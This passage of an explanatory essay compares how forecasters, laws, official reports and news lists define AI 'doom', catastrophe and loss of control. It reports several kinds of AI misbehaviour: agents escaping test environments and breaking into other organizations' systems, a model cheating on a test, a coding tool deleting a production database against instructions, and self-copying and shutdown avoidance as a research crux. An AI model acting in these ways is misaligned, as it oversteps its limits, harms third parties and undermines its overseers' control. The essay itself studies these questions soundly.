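Widening the outcome removes most of the difference between the groups as a ratio, even before the horizon changes. But the gap in percentage points grows from 20 to 27 when the outcome widens, and shrinks only when the horizon moves from 2100 to a thousand years. The forecasters gave no separate figure for extinction after 2100, so we can't test the effect of extending the horizon first. We also can't tell how much of the skeptics' long-run worry is about extinction.

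The ratio falls partly because of arithmetic. If both groups add 7 percentage points for another harm, 0.12% and 20% become about 7% and 27%. The ratio drops from 167 to less than 4, even though neither group has changed its estimate of extinction risk.

Something like this happened in the survey. These are the medians for the kinds of outcome by 2100, adding together the separate forecasts for extinction and for low well-being:

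| By 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | Under 0.1% | 15.5% |
| AI halves the population without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being because of AI | 6.5% | 3% |

The skeptics worry mostly about people living badly, while the concerned group worries mostly about everyone dying. The skeptics are the more pessimistic group about low well-being. Medians don't have to add up, and the concerned group's three figures sum to 23.5%, well below the 35% they gave for the whole set. But the difference between the two groups' patterns is too large to be explained this way. If a skeptic and a concerned participant each said that AI will probably not cause a "bad outcome" this century, they would be ruling out different things.

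The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best outcome. They gave a 38% chance to a future with powerful AI where well-being in the median country is above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave it 13.5%. The skeptics thought it more likely that the future would be middling or that people would decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

The two groups' agreement over a thousand years hides another difference, in timing. The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% between 2200 and 3023. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. If humanity reached 2100 without any of the six outcomes, the concerned group's forecasts would imply a risk of about 8% over the rest of the thousand years, because the group gives 65% to getting that far and 60% to getting through the whole period. The same calculation for the skeptics, with 92.4% and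 70%, gives about 24%, three times the concerned group's figure.

Karger says the groups share a concern but disagree strongly about when it applies. This disagreement is about the world, and it matters for policy because someone who expects the danger in 2040 has much less time to prepare than someone who expects it in 2400. A p(doom) without a date could make the two groups look similar.

Even the wider set doesn't match existential catastrophe exactly. It includes periods of misery and falls in population from which people might recover. It excludes permanent disempowerment if people live well enough, so the future Bob accepts in Nesov's dialogue would probably count as good. No one knows how to forecast a thousand years ahead, either. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, and many participants stressed that their answers were speculative.

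### When AI becomes the main force in events

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability of it arriving by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. So their disagreement about extinction doesn't come from the skeptics thinking such AI is impossible or centuries away.

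Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned and skeptical participants when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

Several skeptics thought that many important tasks would still require people even after AI passed the 95% mark, much as self-driving cars took years to cope with unusual situations. They also expected robots to lag behind software. They suggested that humans and AI might gradually merge, which wouldn't clearly fit any of the survey's categories.

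The concerned group's median forecasts resemble the first odd combination, "takeover is likely, but doom is unlikely". The group expected AI to have displaced humans by 2045, but gave existential catastrophe by 2100 only a 20% chance. Someone who heard just the first forecast would probably guess a much higher figure for the second. The two medians may come from different people, but one person could hold both views, because AI would count as having displaced humans whether or not it took power by force, and whatever it did afterwards.

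Some participants didn't regard displacement as a bad outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project warns that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The dates 2045 and 2450 are therefore poor evidence of when either group expects a disaster. A reader suggested counting only cases where the AI systems could easily kill or torture humans, and where either nobody had meant them to be humanity's successors or they turned out to be seriously misaligned. That would bring the definition closer to the disempowerment Carlsmith worries about, but a panel would have to judge whether the systems were misaligned.

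### What the participants still disagreed about

The participants and the institute proposed about 250 cruxes that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair from opposite groups by only about 1.2 points.

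The crux would narrow the disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned group, whose median forecast would fall from 25% to about 23% if there were no such finding by 2030. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptics gave it only a 1% chance.

Longer-term disagreements mattered more. The groups differed over whether AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, whether killing every last person would stay difficult, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. They also reasoned from opposite starting points, and no definition of extinction will settle which one is better. One concerned participant said the skeptics listed the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, which gives a small number. The concerned group tended to list the things that must all go right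 for humanity to survive, which makes survival look unlikely.

Participants sometimes interpreted even precise wording differently. The institute asked how the forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070. A concerned participant, whom the report calls Vincent, took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% with it and about 14% without it. Another, called Stella, noticed that the fine print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella therefore took the growth as a sign that people knew how to control powerful AI, and put the risk at 1% with it and about 20% without it. Some of this contrast may be a disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from a clause that Stella emphasized and Vincent did not mention.

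"Skeptic" is a misleading label for some of the people in that group. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. These skeptics disagreed with the concerned group about the probabilities but accepted much of the case for acting on the risks.

### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The institute now runs regular surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI harms of very different sizes.

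The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Fifty deaths is close to the threshold for catastrophe in some AI laws. The median expert gave this event a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if it does happen, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

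The larger was a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is almost exactly the tournament's threshold. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The institute asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe related to AI:

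| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A forecaster who shares the experts' medians and expects rapid progress would give 62% to the smaller event by 2050 and 5% to the larger one. These estimates are consistent because any event that kills 800 million people also kills 50, so the 5% is part of the 62%. The other 57% covers everything from an expensive cyberattack that kills nobody to a disaster that kills millions. She could honestly tell one audience that AI will probably cause a disaster and another that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

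In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If she applied the same proportion to 2050, she would put extinction at a little over 1%. Her p(doom) could then be 62%, 5% or about 1%, a far wider range than Christiano's 20% to 46% in 2023.

The experts' answers also show how a disagreement about the pace of progress can look like one about danger. Someone certain of rapid progress and someone certain of slow progress could both accept every number in the table, and so agree about how dangerous each kind of AI is, but they would still put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and 2% respectively.

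Experts gave much higher probabilities in a study that set a much lower bar for "catastrophic". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as a collapse of democratic norms. The study asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organizations add no new safeguards. In Wave 9, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress.

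The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The smaller event in Wave 9 has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about 16% by 2031. That is low compared with 18 separate risks of more than 10% each, unless those risks overlap heavily. The intangible harms may account for some of the difference, and so may the format, since the experts judged each risk separately and MIT reported means, not medians.

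Even Wave 9's definition left experts to decide which catastrophes were related to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two experts who expected the same nuclear war could therefore record it differently if AI had helped to shift the balance of power beforehand. The same issue came up in 2023, when a skeptic called Blake put the probability of AI causing the deaths of 60% of humanity at 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for existential catastrophe. Blake thought AI would be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster on that scale, except an asteroid strike, would probably involve it.

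## Loss of control and catastrophe in laws and official reports

Legislators and official expert panels also write definitions, but for different purposes. A law has to specify when a company must file a report, while an international scientific review has to describe a danger in terms that experts from dozens of countries can accept. Their definitions of "loss of control" range from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction, and a "catastrophe" can be 16 million times smaller than in the forecasting tournament.

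### Three senses of "loss of control"

People use the phrase for at least three situations:

- One AI system acts outside its operator's oversight, but the operator can still stop it. This is an oversight failure.
- An operator loses control of a system and can't get it back. This is a runaway system.
- Humanity can never again direct AI. This is permanent loss of control.

In other industries, "loss of control" often refers to something recoverable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed this usage in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the car industry, that a vehicle has swerved off the driver's intended course. Pilots and drivers often recover from both.

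According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, the early AI safety literature treated loss of control as a threshold. A sufficiently capable system either stayed under human control or posed an existential risk to humanity. *Signals in the Noise* also quotes an AI policy practitioner who considers the term "loss of control" to be "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail technically counts. AI Impacts avoided some of this ambiguity in its survey question about human inability to control advanced AI by specifying that the result was extinction or something similar.

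### How official definitions differ

Companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists loss of control as a systemic risk and defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control more narrowly. The definition in its 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

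Stix and colleagues say loss of control is arguably already happening under the EU's definition. When a model cheats to get a high score on a test, its user has failed to direct it reliably. In another of their examples, an AI coding tool wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. Neither case would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control. The "or" in the EU's wording means that someone who cannot reliably direct a model has lost control of it, even if they can shut it down at once.

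The two definitions also differ over whose control counts. If thieves steal a model and run it, the developer can't shut down their copy, but the thieves still control it. The copy would be a runaway system from the developer's point of view, but it wouldn't be a loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense, because it isn't outside everyone's control. The EU's wording mentions only "humans", so it is less clear whether the theft would qualify.

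The International AI Safety Report changed its definition of loss of control between editions. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is very difficult would count. The main text of the 2026 edition includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly, although its opening summary keeps the older phrase.

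*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Its footnotes add that even when regaining control is impossible, the result won't always be extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might instead be permanently pushed aside or stuck in a dystopia. People might also be unable to regain control of one system, such as a self-copying program that survives every attempt to delete it, but still control every other AI system.

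Some definitions are broader than the EU's. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven kinds of behavior, any of which would meet its definition, and the first is acting contrary to instructions or programming. Other definitions cover a single workplace. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is about AI that developers use internally, and it defines loss of control in terms of changes that AI makes to a company's own code. The table shows roughly the mildest event that each definition would include.

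| Source of the definition | Mildest event that counts |
|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, read literally | A system behaves contrary to its instructions |
| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct a model |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | A developer can't reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes to its code |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Regaining control is possible but extremely costly |
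| Stix and colleagues' "strict" loss of control | Humanity goes extinct |

The last row comes from a scale with three levels. Stix and colleagues call the mildest events "deviation" and the middle ones "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and hard, but not impossible, to contain. They reserve "strict" loss of control for events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. They left human disempowerment out of their study because its outcomes are too uncertain, so a future in which people survive but are disempowered has no clear place on their scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* would call that future an irrecoverable loss of control. Someone who expects it could therefore call the worst kind of loss of control likely on one scale and unlikely on the other.

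### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' computer systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

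These incidents were oversight failures, since the agents exceeded the limits their operators had set. The agents probably weren't runaway systems, because the companies disclosed the breaches themselves, which suggests that the agents didn't stay beyond the companies' control. The incidents seem to fit the EU code's definition of loss of control, but probably not the International AI Safety Report's.

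The possible investigations would examine whether the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. Any fine from the Commission would be for breaking the rules on managing risk, and wouldn't require a finding that humanity was losing control of AI.

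Public statements about the incidents are easy to misread in this way. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She could be demanding that companies keep test agents inside their test environments, or making a statement about who should run the world.

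### "Control has already been lost, but the risk is low"

The two claims are consistent if the first refers to oversight failures like the incidents of 2026 and the second refers to permanent loss of control.

Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 oversight failures over the next decade. She thinks one in 100 will produce a runaway system, and that each runaway system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing permanent loss of control. So she expects ten runaway systems but only about a 1% chance of permanent loss by this route.

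A colleague might accept all her definitions and her forecast of ten runaway systems, but give each one a one-in-20 chance of leading to permanent loss, for a total risk of about 40%. He might argue that an agent escaping a test today is a sign that a more capable one will escape and stay out. She might answer that each discovered failure helps developers improve their safeguards. Agreeing on definitions won't settle their disagreement about what a small failure implies for the chance of a large one.

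Permanent loss of control could also happen without an AI system escaping. People might hand over one decision after another to systems that do exactly what their operators ask, until nobody could take the decisions back. The International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control and deals mainly with the active kind, in which AI systems undermine people's control. Its definition therefore leaves out much of what worries people who mainly fear dependence on AI.

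*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control more broadly, in terms of setting goals and achieving them, so people can lose some control because of AI far below superintelligence. On that definition, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK parliament's upper house, reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The two claims are compatible, though they sound opposed, because the first includes small and partial losses while the second concerns AI systems that evade human control.

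### From 50 casualties to 800 million

US state laws on advanced AI define catastrophe by the number of casualties or cost of damage. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with certain weapons.

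New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier draft of California's bill also used 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A forecaster who tracked New York's definition would have had reason to raise her estimate in March 2026, even though the dangers of AI hadn't changed.

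OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The table compares these thresholds with a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, taken as 800 million people. "Thousands" has no exact lower limit, so the table uses 2,000.

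| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | 800 million divided by the number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 16 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, original | Critical harm | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | 8 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, final | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 16 million |
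| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 400,000 or less |
| Forecasting studies | Catastrophe | 10% of humanity (deaths only) | None | 1 |

These ratios understate the gap, because the laws and OpenAI count serious injuries as well as deaths. Even counting only deaths, a mass-death catastrophe is about 16 million times larger than the legal threshold, while the death of everyone is only ten times larger than a mass-death catastrophe.

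OpenAI's casualty threshold is at least 40 times the legal one, and its damage threshold is about 200 times the legal one. If the worst plausible incident involving a model would injure 300 people, the company could honestly say that the model poses no material risk of severe harm and still have to treat it as a catastrophic risk under California law. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many harms below its threshold.

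An incident that caused $1.1 billion in property damage could count as a catastrophe under California law but as a "deviation" on the scale used by Stix and colleagues. They apply that term to events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks, though they stress that the scale's boundaries are approximate.

Some policies rely less on counting victims. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A developer can test for a capability before anyone is hurt, but it still needs some idea of what counts as a catastrophe to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

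### Why regulators and philosophers choose different thresholds

A regulator needs a threshold that officials and companies can check. Courts can count casualties and estimate damage, but finding out whether civilization recovers could take centuries. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists some of SB 53's criteria for deciding which developers the law should cover, including how complex that decision would be and whether outsiders could verify it. The same concerns favor a simple numerical threshold for harm.

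A low threshold can also help the government act before a much larger disaster. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. If developers had to report only when 800 million people were at risk, officials would have few cases to learn from.

The disadvantage of a low threshold is that it puts very different events in one category. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord set a much higher bar because they want to identify losses from which humanity could never recover. Fifty deaths are a tragedy, but they don't limit what humanity can do a century later. Nobody could confirm that a loss was permanent when it happened, but this matters less to philosophers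 because they don't have to enforce their definitions.

The legal definition covers many events that philosophers would consider minor, but it could miss some of the existential catastrophes they fear most. If AI systems gradually and permanently took power without killing or seriously injuring anyone or damaging any property, no single incident would meet California's threshold. The slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes could also fall below it if each incident stayed small.

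### Quoting a figure for the wrong catastrophe

Confusing the two thresholds can make AI seem far more dangerous than a forecast implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's 62% figure uses a threshold of only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If a journalist reported it as the chance of an "AI catastrophe", readers might imagine hundreds of millions of deaths. An analyst who multiplied 62% by 800 million would get about 500 million expected deaths, although the forecast includes events in which nobody dies.

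The opposite mistake can make a law seem unnecessary. SB 53 covers incidents with as few as 51 serious injuries, which are presumably much more likely than a mass-death catastrophe. The same panel's 1% by 2030 is only for a mass-death catastrophe, so a lobbyist who quoted it to argue that California has no need to regulate catastrophic risk would understate the risk the law covers.

Even accurate summaries can change the threshold slightly. The bill analysis for the California Legislature describes catastrophic risks as those resulting in "more than 50 deaths" or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody could meet the law's definition but not the summary's.

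## Lists and news reports of p(doom) figures

Journalists and bloggers often collect p(doom)s from well-known people and print them in a single column. These people have usually answered different questions, but the list makes their figures look like answers to the same one.

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of estimates from 39 people, ranging from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.999999% at the top of Yampolskiy's range. According to its introduction, the outcomes differ between predictions, but two-thirds of the entries have no note explaining what the person meant. For six of the others, the notes and quoted statements give the following details.

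| Person | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not given | Not given |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | AI takeover | Not given | World-changing AI arrives very soon |
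| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Not given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | Not given | Not given | Someone creates superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | Not given |

Karnofsky's entry is the range of odds he found reasonable, rather than an estimate. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%. Bengio's 20% covers more than takeover because it also includes people turning AI against humanity.

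The table's dates can also mislead. It dates Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% to May 2025, which is when a Wikipedia editor consulted the source page. Legg gave the estimate in 2011.

The table lists Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, at 0–10%, based on a July 2025 podcast. His estimate was for "x-risk", short for existential risk, and the table has no note on whether he meant only extinction or the broader sense that Bostrom and Ord use. Readers can't reliably rank his estimate against the others without knowing which he meant.

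The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) with a shorter list. He introduces it by contrasting people who think the risk of human extinction is zero with people who give any other number, so readers will probably take every figure as an estimate of extinction risk. But Christiano's 10–20% was his estimate for humans irreversibly losing control of AI, and the 5–10% for machine learning researchers came from an AI Impacts question that combined extinction with disempowerment. Alexander marks only Karnofsky's 50% as different, describing it as "on a somewhat related question".

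Alexander's list gives Scott Aaronson's p(doom) as 2%. Wikipedia's table gives it as 5–50%, based on an interview from October 2026, three and a half years later. Aaronson said the newer range depended on the definition of doom, and he was counting every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. He may have become more worried in that time, but readers can't tell from the two lists how much of the increase is a change of mind.

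### Pairs whose order changes

Alexander puts his own figure at about 33% and says he finds it very plausible that "we die", though survival is more likely. Christiano's figure in Alexander's list is lower than that, but the 50% in Wikipedia's table is higher. Christiano held both estimates at the same time, and neither is about dying. His 2023 figure for most people dying was 20%, also lower than Alexander's. Even this comparison is a little uncertain, because Christiano counted only deaths within ten years of powerful AI and Alexander set no deadline.

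It is unclear whether Christiano or Hubinger thinks extinction is more likely. Wikipedia's table lists Christiano at 50% and Hubinger at "over 10%", which makes Christiano look far more pessimistic. A note gives 20% as Christiano's figure for "human extinction", but he gave that figure for most people dying, so his figure for extinction itself should be lower. Hubinger gave only a minimum, which is consistent with both 11% and 40%.

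The table's entries for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are even less informative, since both are "above 0%", which rules out only zero. Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", which suggests that his estimate is not near the bottom of the scale.

Some figures can be compared even though they cover different outcomes and periods. Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over about a century, while Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade. Hubinger's outcome is narrower and his deadline is earlier, but his figure is higher. If he regards everyone's death as an existential catastrophe, he must give Ord's outcome a higher probability than Ord does.

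### Hubinger's forecast in the news

Hubinger gave his figure in response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Coxon announced on X on September 8, 2026. In his posts, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

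Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". In the same post, quoted by TechSpot, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He rated the risk from current models as low and did not explain how AI might kill everyone, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

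Hubinger's forecast is fairly precise for a social media post, with an outcome, a deadline and a minimum probability. Coxon's has a deadline but no probability, since something that "could" happen may have a 1% chance or a 50% chance. The deadlines also differ by about six years, as The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noted. Other outlets blurred them:

- Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's forecast runs to 2036.
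- The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" under the headline.
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly and then describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

The change of date matters because Hubinger would put a risk of only about 4% before the end of 2030 if he thought the total was exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years. He didn't say how he would spread the risk, so nobody can convert his forecast into one for 2030.

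*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omits "more than" before "10%" in its headline. Its summary also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. With that condition, the 10% would apply only to a world that lacks such safeguards, and the overall probability could be much lower.

All these outlets stated the outcome along with Hubinger's figure, perhaps because "kill all humans" is hard to misunderstand. The outcome became less clear when writers compared his figure with other people's.

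### How four writers used the term

In the Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". Scribner warns that some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. But the article then gives figures for Yampolskiy, Musk, Amodei and Hinton without sorting them by meaning. It also includes a chart of the MIT study's estimates of catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest estimate, 21.5%, is close to Musk's 20%, but the MIT study counted $100 billion in damage as catastrophic even if nobody died.

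Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presents Hubinger's view as one that influential figures have echoed for years, citing Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". It calls "doom" a catch-all for different causes of catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI or AI escaping control, rather than for different outcomes. It also quotes Christiano, who distinguishes between outcomes. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it without better alignment, and says most people "could die" if that happens.

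Hinton and Hubinger may agree less than Axios suggests. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, noted in a 2024 version of its *List of p(doom) values* that Hinton's figure was for extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated. If his 10–20% has the same horizon and he spreads the risk evenly, that is roughly 3 to 7% per decade. Hubinger would then be more pessimistic than Hinton, although Hinton's number looks at least as high.

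Shendruk defines doom as human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. Amodei's figure was originally the chance of things going "really, really badly", which Scribner's article changed to the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" before Shendruk listed it as the chance of extinction. Shendruk also reports that the most worried group in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median 4.75% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Because the two figures are for different outcomes, they don't show that Amodei is two to five times as worried as that group.

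Shendruk's main objection to p(doom) is that it is a hunch with no data or agreed method behind it. Clear definitions wouldn't answer this objection, because people can guess badly even about a well-defined event.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, expands the term to "probability of doom" without defining it further, and contrasts Hubinger's forecast with those of a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger's forecast is about a different outcome, AI killing everyone by 2036, but that would also mean a billion deaths by 2050. Hubinger must therefore give more than 10% to an event that the AI systems put below 5%, so the two forecasts disagree even after allowing for the different outcomes.

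The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids most of these problems by stating his definition. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean the risk of extinction from AI, and "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of that extinction. This is narrower than the technical sense, but it lets him calculate that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation wouldn't work for existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because some of those catastrophes kill nobody.

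### Should people stop using p(doom)?

Isaac King, who listed some of the many readings of p(doom) in 2024, thinks people should stop using the term. He argues that each reading depends on different questions, so two people may argue about whether alignment is hard when they actually disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI. He also thinks the term is unpersuasive, because most people find explicit probabilities strange and opponents dismiss them as made up, as Shendruk later did. He notes that campaigners convinced the public about climate change and nuclear war without building their case around such numbers. King adds that using p(doom) has become a sign of belonging to the group of people worried about AI, which makes it easy for critics to dismiss the whole group.

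King recommends describing a specific outcome to people who are comfortable with probability and using ordinary language with everyone else. One of his examples of ordinary language was that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. Coxon used almost the same phrase in 2026, without giving a percentage, and reached an enormous audience. But Axios reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. Hubinger's number may have helped, but so may his job or his blunt wording. The attention also doesn't show that the number persuaded people, and both Shendruk and Harford responded to it by questioning whether such numbers are worth anything.

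A common reply to King is that the ambiguity is easy to fix. One commenter on a later LessWrong post that also criticized the term wrote, "Just define it when you ask the question or answer it." They give a probability that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and add that more complicated bad outcomes are also likely. The post's author answered that vague statements are harmless when listeners know they are vague. Listeners know to ask for details when they hear "I'm worried about AI", but may think they already understand when they hear "40%".

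Defining the term would have helped Alice and Bob, who could question each other, but it helps less once other people repeat the number. Hubinger stated his outcome and deadline in one sentence, and eight days later Shendruk had changed the deadline. A list needs to include the definition with each figure, and a single column of percentages has no room for it.

Others defend p(doom) as a rough way to find large disagreements. Liron Shapira, host of the interview show Doom Debates, says that more than a third of his guests reject the range from 10 to 90%, and that this explains much of what they think about policy. *In partial defence of p(doom)* suggests asking people who work at leading AI companies for their number. Someone who answers 80% already accepts the overall picture and is ready to discuss what to do about it, while someone who answers less than 1% probably doesn't know the arguments.

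The inference from a low number is unreliable. According to the later LessWrong post, some people accept that AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) at about 0% because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive for science or trade. They would fail the test despite knowing the arguments well. A high number is also ambiguous, but it does show that the speaker expects something very bad.

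### Public statements and private beliefs

Published figures are good evidence of how people use "doom" but much weaker evidence of what AI experts believe, because people get onto these lists by being well known and willing to give a number.

People may also speak differently in public than in private. According to Axios, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. Fortune reported that skeptics suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. Readers can't tell from public quotations which effect is larger.

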